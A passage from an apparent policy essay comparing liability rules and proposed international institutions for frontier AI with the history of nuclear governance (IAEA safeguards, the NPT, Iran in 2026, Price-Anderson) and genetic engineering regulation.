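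In Shavell's earlier model, society wants the firm to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm whose assets y are smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y instead.

The gap could be large for AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company worth $1 trillion develops a system with a 0.1% chance of doing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion. But the company can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected liability is 0.1% of that, or $1 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to society and $500 million to the company. If it cost $2 billion, the company would have no financial reason to take it.

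Nobody knows whether 0.1% is right, but the company bears 1% of the expected harm even if the chance of disaster is one in a million, because its share is its worth divided by the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to speculative probabilities therefore does not affect this premise, though it matters when a government decides how much to spend on closing the gap.

Liability based on fault can work better than strict liability here. Suppose, again for illustration, that $1.5 million of precautions would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, and that the firm owns $100 million. Under strict liability, the precautions reduce the firm's expected payment from $2 million to $1 million, so they are not worth the cost to the firm. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so the precautions save it the whole $2 million. But this works only if a court can determine what proper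 care would have been, and frontier AI has no settled standard.

Shavell finds limits in the other remedies too. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, a firm with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy may decide that extra inspections are a waste of money. In the AI example, no insurer could pay $100 trillion. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) adds that minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance can both keep poorer firms out of an activity even when their participation would benefit society. Prison can deter people who have little money to lose, but it is costly.

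A court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, but it can after a smaller accident that might have ended much worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in such cases to reflect the larger risk the company took. He would combine them with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

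In the illustrative AI example, $99 billion of the expected harm falls outside the company's expected liability. Suppose the same practices also create a 50% chance of a smaller accident. Punitive damages of $198 billion after that accident would restore the missing incentive, because a 50% chance of paying $198 billion adds $99 billion to the company's expected liability. If the chance were only 5%, the damages would have to be $1.98 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. With these numbers, the remedy stops working once the chance falls below about 10%.

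It also fails if the company can prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training a model to avoid only the mistakes that people notice. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. For a punitive award of $198 billion, the small accident itself would therefore normally have to do at least $22 billion of damage.

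Weil's proposal adapts existing courts, which could make a new agency less necessary if small accidents are common and have the same causes as large ones. But if a catastrophe could happen without smaller accidents first, only a rule imposed in advance could prevent it.

### Foreign developers and private knowledge

Even a competent national regulator may have no power over a developer abroad. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, add that national rules may not protect even the country that makes them, because accidents and misuse abroad can harm it. Governments also hesitate to restrict their own companies for fear of falling behind. Bostrom describes a harsher case that better policing at home would not solve, in which a new weapon gives every state a reason to strike first although all would be safer if none did.

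One state can still bind others to a limited extent. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists unilateral regulation among the main approaches to governing AI worldwide. A state can restrict exports of essential chips, or adopt rules that spread abroad, as EU rules sometimes do. But this influence lasts only as long as others need the chips or access to its market.

Governments also depend on developers to disclose what they are building. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments learned about a new model when its developer announced it or chose to warn them. Even developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Several governments have therefore used computing power as a rough proxy for danger, applying extra scrutiny to models whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic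 operations.

Lack of information is the weakest of the four reasons for a new institution, because a legislature can order companies to report to an agency that already exists. The agency would need staff who understood the reports, but it could hire them. A new body is easier to justify when several countries need one another's companies checked and none trusts the others to do it.

### Who would decide, and what they would check

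The proposals differ mainly in who would get power and how much. Ho and colleagues describe four possible international bodies. Belfield would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). That year, Bernie Sanders, a US senator, and Alex Sobel, a British MP, proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the smartest humans.

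| Proposal | Who would decide | What they would check | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | An intergovernmental body of experts | The evidence on AI's benefits and risks | None |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Governments, perhaps with companies and civic groups | Compliance with safety standards | Possibly audits, certificates or licences |
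| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | A partnership of governments and companies | Who can safely have access to advanced AI | Access as a reward for taking part |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Leading researchers | Dangers in models and ways to reduce them | None |
| International agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | National regulators, which an international agency monitors | Large training runs, data centres and chips | No advanced chips for states that do not comply |
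| Pacing (Amodei) | Companies at first, later governments | Companies' work, through outside evaluators based there | Voluntary at first |
| Bans (Sanders, Sobel) | National legislatures | Whether a system counts as superintelligent | National law |

Ho and colleagues describe four bodies, of which only the governance organisation could directly restrain a developer. They warn that its standards might not keep up with the technology and that states might see little reason to join. The expert commission would resemble the UN's climate panel. But *International AI Institutions* cites an objection that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments, whereas scientists still disagree about many AI risks. The research project might lack access to the best models, or draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

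Belfield sets out a longer sequence of steps. Developers would first notify their government before a large training run, and later submit evidence that the run was safe or even wait for approval. Auditors would check data centres for secret runs, for instance by sending coded challenges to random chips, since a late answer might mean that a chip was busy with unreported work. Outside testers would examine the model before release. An international agency would then certify each country's system, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

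Making access to AI chips conditional on inspections is the most concrete answer to the charge that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies, while the items that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A country that wanted the chips would therefore have a strong reason to accept inspections.

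The argument depends on dangerous models continuing to need enormous computing power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more groups could afford it. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make his designs much less compelling. He also says they may take years or decades to build, which is a serious problem if the danger comes sooner.

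Strict rules may also suit the companies that lead the market. They can afford lawyers and safety tests, and regulators often need their help to write the standards. Ho and two of his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and another worked at OpenAI. This shows how much of the relevant expertise is inside the industry, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Belfield's thresholds would exempt smaller developers, which answers part of the objection. But he also explores merging the largest training runs into one project of the United States, its allies and leading companies. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or states, but it would concentrate commercial and political power.

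Capture is a concern for Amodei's proposal too. The news agency ANI reported that the proposal had three steps: outside evaluators based inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators inside a company could learn things that a government would otherwise miss. But they could not stop a dangerous project unless someone gave them that authority, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Competitors that agree on how fast to develop their products may also be protecting their profits, so a public authority would need to supervise the agreement.

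The proposed bans would take the decision to build superintelligence away from companies. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Sam Raus, a commentator who opposes both bills, replies that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. He expects China to ignore a ban, and thinks existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft can address the real dangers with narrow amendments.

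Raus is right that the definition is a problem, because lawmakers would have to identify forbidden projects before anyone has finished one. They could use a proxy such as computing power, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. His point about China applies to any purely national ban, and supporters would need something like Belfield's chip agreement to answer it. But his trust in existing criminal law does not address irreversible harm, because prosecutors usually act after a crime.

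### A regime complex

In 2023 Altman and two other founders of OpenAI suggested an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate change already has one, which includes UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, special funds and a network of cities.

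Klein and Patrick accept that some tasks may need entirely new institutions, but think governments will more often extend the powers and skills of existing ones. One body could assess the science while another sets standards for military use. A small group of countries could move ahead when the whole UN cannot agree, and governments could begin with non-binding rules while they negotiate treaties. *International AI Institutions* also describes a trend of states extending old institutions and norms instead of creating new ones. However, the review suggests that new bodies might be better suited to the novelty and stakes of advanced AI.

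Another reason to involve many institutions is that, as *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues, catastrophe may come from interactions between social, cultural and natural processes, many of which would not look catastrophic on their own. For example, a failure of food supplies might combine with a financial crisis and a war. An agency that watched only AI laboratories could miss this kind of danger even if it did its job well.

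Klein and Patrick warn that under the looser arrangement, nobody would be responsible for filling gaps or preventing duplicated work. A government that disliked one body's rules could turn to another body or set up a rival. They see cyberspace as a cautionary example, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance badly fragmented.

These weaknesses matter most for catastrophic risk. If most countries adopt good rules for medical AI, their patients benefit even if other countries refuse. But if one attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, a single country without safeguards could endanger everyone. A regime complex could still include one body with real power to inspect the few largest training projects, while existing institutions dealt with everything else. That body would need the consent of the countries hosting those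 projects, and in 2024 Klein and Patrick expected competition between major powers and between companies to work against it.

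## Nuclear technology

Governments have built more institutions for nuclear technology than for any other technology. These include a special secrecy law, licensing agencies, an international inspectorate, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and a separate system for compensating victims. Most are more than fifty years old, so they also give some idea of how such institutions age.

### From the 1946 Act to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

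The US Congress put nuclear technology under government control with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Private firms could not own the material for a bomb or the plants that produced it. Information about making weapons or nuclear fuel was secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, even someone who had never worked for the government. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the work from the army. The act also stopped officials from sharing secrets with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the first bomb. These restrictions did little to delay other countries. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain tested its own in 1952.

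In 1954 Congress let private companies run reactors under licence and told the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics thought the two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress separated them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, while research and promotion went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. A dedicated agency can therefore have a conflict of interest if it has to promote the technology it regulates.

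In March 1946, a group led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, sent a plan for international control of nuclear technology to a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department. The group included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report began with a weakness of inspection. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspectors could then treat any national enrichment plant as a violation, whatever its purpose.

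President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was behind in nuclear technology, wanted countries to destroy their bombs before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. It abstained when a UN commission voted in December, and the Baruch Plan never took effect.

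In 1957, governments instead created a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not use its help to make weapons. It owned no mines and ran no enrichment plants, and at first it inspected only particular sites and shipments.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a larger role. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

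### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the checks that tell the IAEA whether a country is keeping its promise. A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. If B is the amount at the start of a period, X what arrives, Y what leaves and E what staff measure at the end, the material unaccounted for is

(B + X − Y) − E.

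If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 60 and ships 50, it should hold 110. If staff find only 109, someone has to establish whether the unaccounted-for kilogram is stuck in the pipes, stolen or the result of measurement error.

The agency compares such losses with the amount needed for one bomb, which it sets at about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. In a large plant, even good accounts can miss a loss of that size. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can be up to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore visit plants, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. For material that could be used directly in a bomb, the agency aims to detect a loss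 within about a month.

If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot resolve a problem, they report it to the agency's director general, who takes it to a board of 35 countries. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose sanctions that bind every state, and each of its five permanent members can veto them.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly produced accurate accounts of its nuclear material, but these covered only what Iraq chose to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme that was enriching uranium by several methods. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors had been visiting.

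The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency went from asking whether declared material was missing to asking whether a country was hiding anything. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran, for example, never ratified it.

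The IAEA detected North Korea's cheating more than ten years before the country's first bomb test. This gave other governments time to respond, but they found no threat or offer that permanently changed North Korea's mind. Inspectors arrived in 1992, and their samples soon indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and said it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, but North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT lets a country withdraw on three months' notice, so a member can acquire nuclear knowledge and equipment as a civilian user and then leave.

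### Iran in 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain nuclear material at several undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Inspectors left at the end of the month, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates come from a November 2026 report by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026).

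Before the attacks, the agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kilograms, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%, a short technical step from 60%. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs. In November 2026, the four Western governments leading the pressure on Iran told the board that inspectors had lost track of this material for about 18 months, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

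Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due the next day, but attacks on Iran began that day, before anyone could inspect the plant. Libnanews reported in *Iran* (2026) that the International Atomic Energy Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, but cautioned that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the referral and hold vetoes. After the previous referral, in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The procedure has not changed since then, but the council's permanent members no longer agree.

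By 13 November, inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant that year. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats end. The United States and its European allies reply that no country may suspend its safeguards on its own. The bombing may have damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but it also interrupted the inspections through which other countries learned what Iran had. Iran's refusal to allow full inspections added to that loss of knowledge.

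### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

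Kennedy described what might happen if efforts at control failed, so the gap between his numbers and today's does not measure the treaty's effect. The treaty's membership is also a poor guide to its effect, because countries that did not want a bomb had little reason not to sign. Many of the countries that could have built one, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. Making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb was expensive and hard to hide. But cost alone rarely stops a determined government. Pakistan and North Korea, for example, both built bombs while they were poor.

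South Korea and Taiwan are more informative, because both explored nuclear weapons while they were joining the NPT or already belonged to it. American officials discovered the work and pressed them to stop, and both depended heavily on the United States for their defence. The alliance was probably decisive in these cases, but the treaty helped because it had already committed both governments to inspections and made building a bomb a treaty violation.

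Some of the other explanations also depend partly on the treaty. Fissile material is scarce partly because uranium enrichment is difficult and partly because exporters refuse to sell equipment without safeguards. For its 1974 test, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporting countries then formed a group to tighten their rules. Without the treaty, export controls would therefore have been weaker too. The treaty explains some of the gap, but how much cannot be determined from the historical record, and it probably would have achieved much less without American alliances.

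### Arms limits after New START

The United States and Russia have limited their arsenals through separate treaties. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

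Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. The US government wanted a new agreement that included China, but China refused. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the US and Russia were not discussing the matter (*How the American "better" became the enemy of the good*, 2026). On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). It also had no timetable, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

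New START lost its inspections and then Russia's participation while its limits remained formally in force, so the treaty had failed the knowledge test well before it expired.

### Price-Anderson and the cost of an accident

In the 1950s, American power companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry must pay the public after an accident. The act set aside much of ordinary liability law. After a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but their combined compensation cannot exceed the cap unless Congress votes for more money.

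Money for accident damage comes from two layers. The company that runs the reactor buys $500 million of private insurance, the most available for a site according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 large commercial reactors contribute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put their maximum contribution at $158.0 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge.

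| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| 95 reactors at $158.0 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Total without the surcharge | $15.5 billion |
| Total with the 5% surcharge | about $16.3 billion |

The insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and no accident has yet required the second layer of coverage. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation alone for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, or roughly $70 billion at the time. The American fund would cover less than a quarter of that.

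According to EBSCO's summary, critics say the liability cap is a subsidy that the nuclear industry could not exist without, and that it favours nuclear power over other energy sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with encouraging private investment. However, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Japan's part in a $40 billion reactor project in Tennessee and Alabama had stalled because its lenders feared having to pay for an American meltdown. US officials had given only a verbal promise that the lenders would not have to pay, according to a repost by nuclear-news, *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

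These two arguments are compatible. If nobody would build a reactor without the cap, the industry needs it, but it is also a subsidy because the public bears part of the risk. The disagreement is about whether nuclear power is worth it.

The act also partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. The second layer raises far more money than most single owners could pay. But it gives owners little reason to be careful, because the owner of the reactor that melted down contributes the same amount per reactor as everyone else. Owners have stronger reasons to be careful, such as the risk of losing a plant worth billions of dollars or its licence. They also have a reason to watch one another, and after Three Mile Island the power companies founded an institute to inspect each other's plants.

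The fund also depends on owners being able to pay when they are billed. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* examined this problem for plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies are not normally responsible for their debts.

### Reactor licensing reform

Since the cap weakens the threat of lawsuits, the public depends heavily on the NRC's licences. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and decide faster. The main proposal appeared by early July 2026 and ran to 553 pages, as Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

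Two narrower rules are final. Under the first, new contested hearings from 3 December 2026 follow one of three tracks with strict deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The most complex cases usually have an 18-month schedule. The second, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets a company support its application with evidence from a demonstration reactor that the energy or war department has approved.

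Opponents of the second rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the NRC that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The agency replied that it would still review every application itself and that safety standards would not change, as FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Supporters find the old process slow and expensive, and reusing good test data is sensible. But the Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power, so the NRC needs staff who can review the department's evidence critically, and it is losing them. One of its commissioners told Congress in May that the most experienced staff were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more posts.

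### The four tests

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has clear authority over American reactors. It acts before they open, and it can inspect them and close them. It passes all four tests as long as it has enough expert staff and the independence to refuse an application, but it could lose either without any change to the law that created it.

The international system is better at detecting violations than at preventing or punishing them. The IAEA has authority only over countries that consent to it, which excludes most of the nuclear activity in India, Israel and Pakistan, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose. Where inspectors have access, the agency tracks declared material very well, and the Additional Protocol gives them a fair chance of finding secret sites. In North Korea, the agency warned other governments early enough for them to act.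 The system is weakest at giving countries a reason to comply, because the agency relies on the Security Council for enforcement, and any permanent member can veto action against an ally. Even so, a country that wants a bomb now has to hide from inspectors or expel them, and either gives other governments a reason to act.

### Which features AI shares

Training the most capable AI models, like making fissile material, requires large, expensive facilities. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A data centre of that size would be hard to hide. AI also has both civilian and military uses, its harms can cross borders, and a leading country may refuse to give up its advantage first, as the United States did in 1946. These similarities explain the appeal of an IAEA for AI.

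The accounting method does not work for the models themselves, because someone can steal a model by copying it, which leaves the original in place. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium leaves the plant with 25 kilograms less, and the missing amount appears in its books. Inspectors could count chips as they count uranium, but they would also need something like Belfield's data-centre audits to detect unreported work.

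Nuclear inspectors also work with thresholds that hardly change. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, and enrichment is measured on a clear scale, from the 3.67% that Iran accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal to the 90% needed for a bomb. AI has no comparable scale, and the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in AI as Normal Technology that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. The regime did need major repair after Iraq, but by then the NPT had been in force for more than two decades. An AI agreement might need repair on that scale before all its members had ratified it.

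Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies develop frontier AI, sell it to millions of customers and can earn money from each improvement. Governments had also seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima before nuclear negotiations began, but no AI disaster has shown them what they need to prevent.

Price-Anderson's fund would be easier to copy. Five AI companies could match its second layer by promising $3 billion each, and the richest could afford far more. Each would then have a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the fund works only if one company has an accident while the others can still pay, and if courts can identify the victims and value their losses. Those conditions are more likely to hold after damage to a power grid than after a catastrophe that destroys the companies or the courts.

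## Genetic engineering and pathogen research

Genetic engineering began in university laboratories, not in a secret government program as nuclear technology did, and the scientists who developed it were the first to restrict it. The United States later regulated genetically engineered crops and foods under existing statutes, while the European Union wrote a separate law for them. For research that could make pathogens more dangerous, the United States has relied mostly on conditions attached to federal research grants, which do not bind anyone working without federal money.

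### From a voluntary pause to a city ordinance

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying a harmful gene might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until someone had assessed the danger. They had no legal power to enforce this pause, but as far as anyone knows, other scientists observed it.

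In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier, so the meeting settled only the question of laboratory accidents.

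The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into its Guidelines of June 1976. Universities had to set up biosafety committees and submit the riskiest projects to NIH for review, and they could lose their grants if they broke the rules. Companies without federal funding had no legal duty to follow the rules, although many did so voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to cover private laboratories too, but none became law.

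NIH relaxed the Guidelines several times from 1978 on, as experience suggested that most recombinant DNA work was less dangerous than feared. It could do this without waiting for Congress. This flexibility is close to what Collingridge recommended, though it would have helped much less if a dangerous microbe had already escaped.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap that Congress had left. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for work in the second-highest of four risk classes. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off while a board of residents studied the research. The board's members, who included a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer, spent several months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with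 some extra safeguards. The following month the council enacted the recommendations in an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it.

The rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, moved to Cambridge a few years later, and many others followed. They came largely for the universities, so their arrival doesn't prove that the ordinance attracted them, but it is evidence against the fear that a city board of laypeople would wreck the field.

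Britain achieved the same coverage nationally. From 1978 it required all public and private laboratories to notify the authorities before they began genetic manipulation. It did this through regulations under a general workplace safety act of 1974, which Parliament had not written with biology in mind. The American gap therefore came from enforcing the rules through grants, and an existing institution with a different kind of power could have closed it.

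### Engineered products under old law and new law

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered crops, foods and microbes. The Reagan administration decided that existing statutes were enough. Its Coordinated Framework of 1986 divided the products among three agencies based on what they were rather than how they were made. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) took plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and some microbes. For a maize plant that makes its own insecticide, the EPA examines the insecticide, the USDA the plant, and the FDA the food.

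Some products fit the old statutes poorly. USDA regulated engineered crops under a law on plant pests, which covered most early ones only because developers had used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert the genes. In 2011 the department concluded that it could not regulate a new herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, because the company had made it without using a plant pest. The FDA regulated a fast-growing salmon as a new animal drug, reasoning that the added DNA was the drug. The agency took about 20 years to approve the fish, and in 2020 a federal court ruled that it had not properly assessed what would happen if the salmon escaped.

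The European Community chose a dedicated law, a 1990 directive that required approval before anyone released a genetically modified organism into the environment or sold it. Under the stricter directive that replaced it in 2001, a company applies to one national authority and submits an assessment of the environmental risks. If other governments object, the European Food Safety Authority gives a scientific opinion and the governments vote. If there is no clear majority either way, the European Commission decides. An approval lasts at most ten years, and the company has to monitor the product throughout.

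This procedure produced very few decisions on growing crops. From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new engineered crops, because several governments refused to support any. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. An application to grow one maize variety in Europe, known as 1507, stalled for more than a decade after its developer filed it in 2001. In 2013 an EU court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The next year, 19 of 28 governments opposed the maize, too few to reject it under the voting rules, but the Commission still did not approve it.

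American regulators have cleared more than 100 engineered plants, and more than 90% of the maize, soya and cotton that American farmers plant is genetically engineered. European farmers grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain. But the EU has approved imports of dozens of engineered crops that its farmers may not grow, largely for animal feed, so the difference in safety between the two systems is smaller than the difference in planting suggests.

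Neither side has found much harm to health. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than other foods. The European Commission had reached a similar view in 2010, after funding 130 research projects over 25 years. The American committee did find one serious agricultural problem. Many weeds had evolved resistance to a single herbicide because farmers relied so heavily on crops that tolerate it. None of the three agencies was responsible for managing how farmers used the herbicide nationwide.

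The worst American failures were commercial. In 1998 the EPA approved a maize called StarLink for animals only, because it could not rule out allergic reactions in people. Two years later StarLink turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who reported reactions and found no evidence that the maize had caused them. In 2006 traces of an unapproved engineered rice appeared in the American harvest, and export markets closed. Its developer, Bayer, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million. Courts handled the rice case well because the victims were known and could price their losses, and Bayer could afford to pay.

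The stricter law did not make Europeans trust the technology. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, 54% of Europeans said that genetically modified food was not good for them or their families. In a similar Pew Research Center survey in 2018, 49% of Americans said such food was worse for their health than other food. The surveys were worded differently and taken eight years apart, so the gap means little. The timing of the technology's arrival also affected trust in Europe. Engineered soya arrived there in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef that ministers had called safe.

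### Gene editing and the latest changes

Both systems struggled with gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 directive covered edited plants. Plants that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals remained exempt, although those methods change DNA far less precisely. The directive listed the techniques legislators knew about in 2001, so gene editing, a newer method, faced the stricter rules.

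In 2020 a USDA rule exempted genetically engineered plants from regulation if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Farm and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule. The judge found that the department had not adequately explained why it departed from its earlier conclusions about the risks, and the older rules came back into force.

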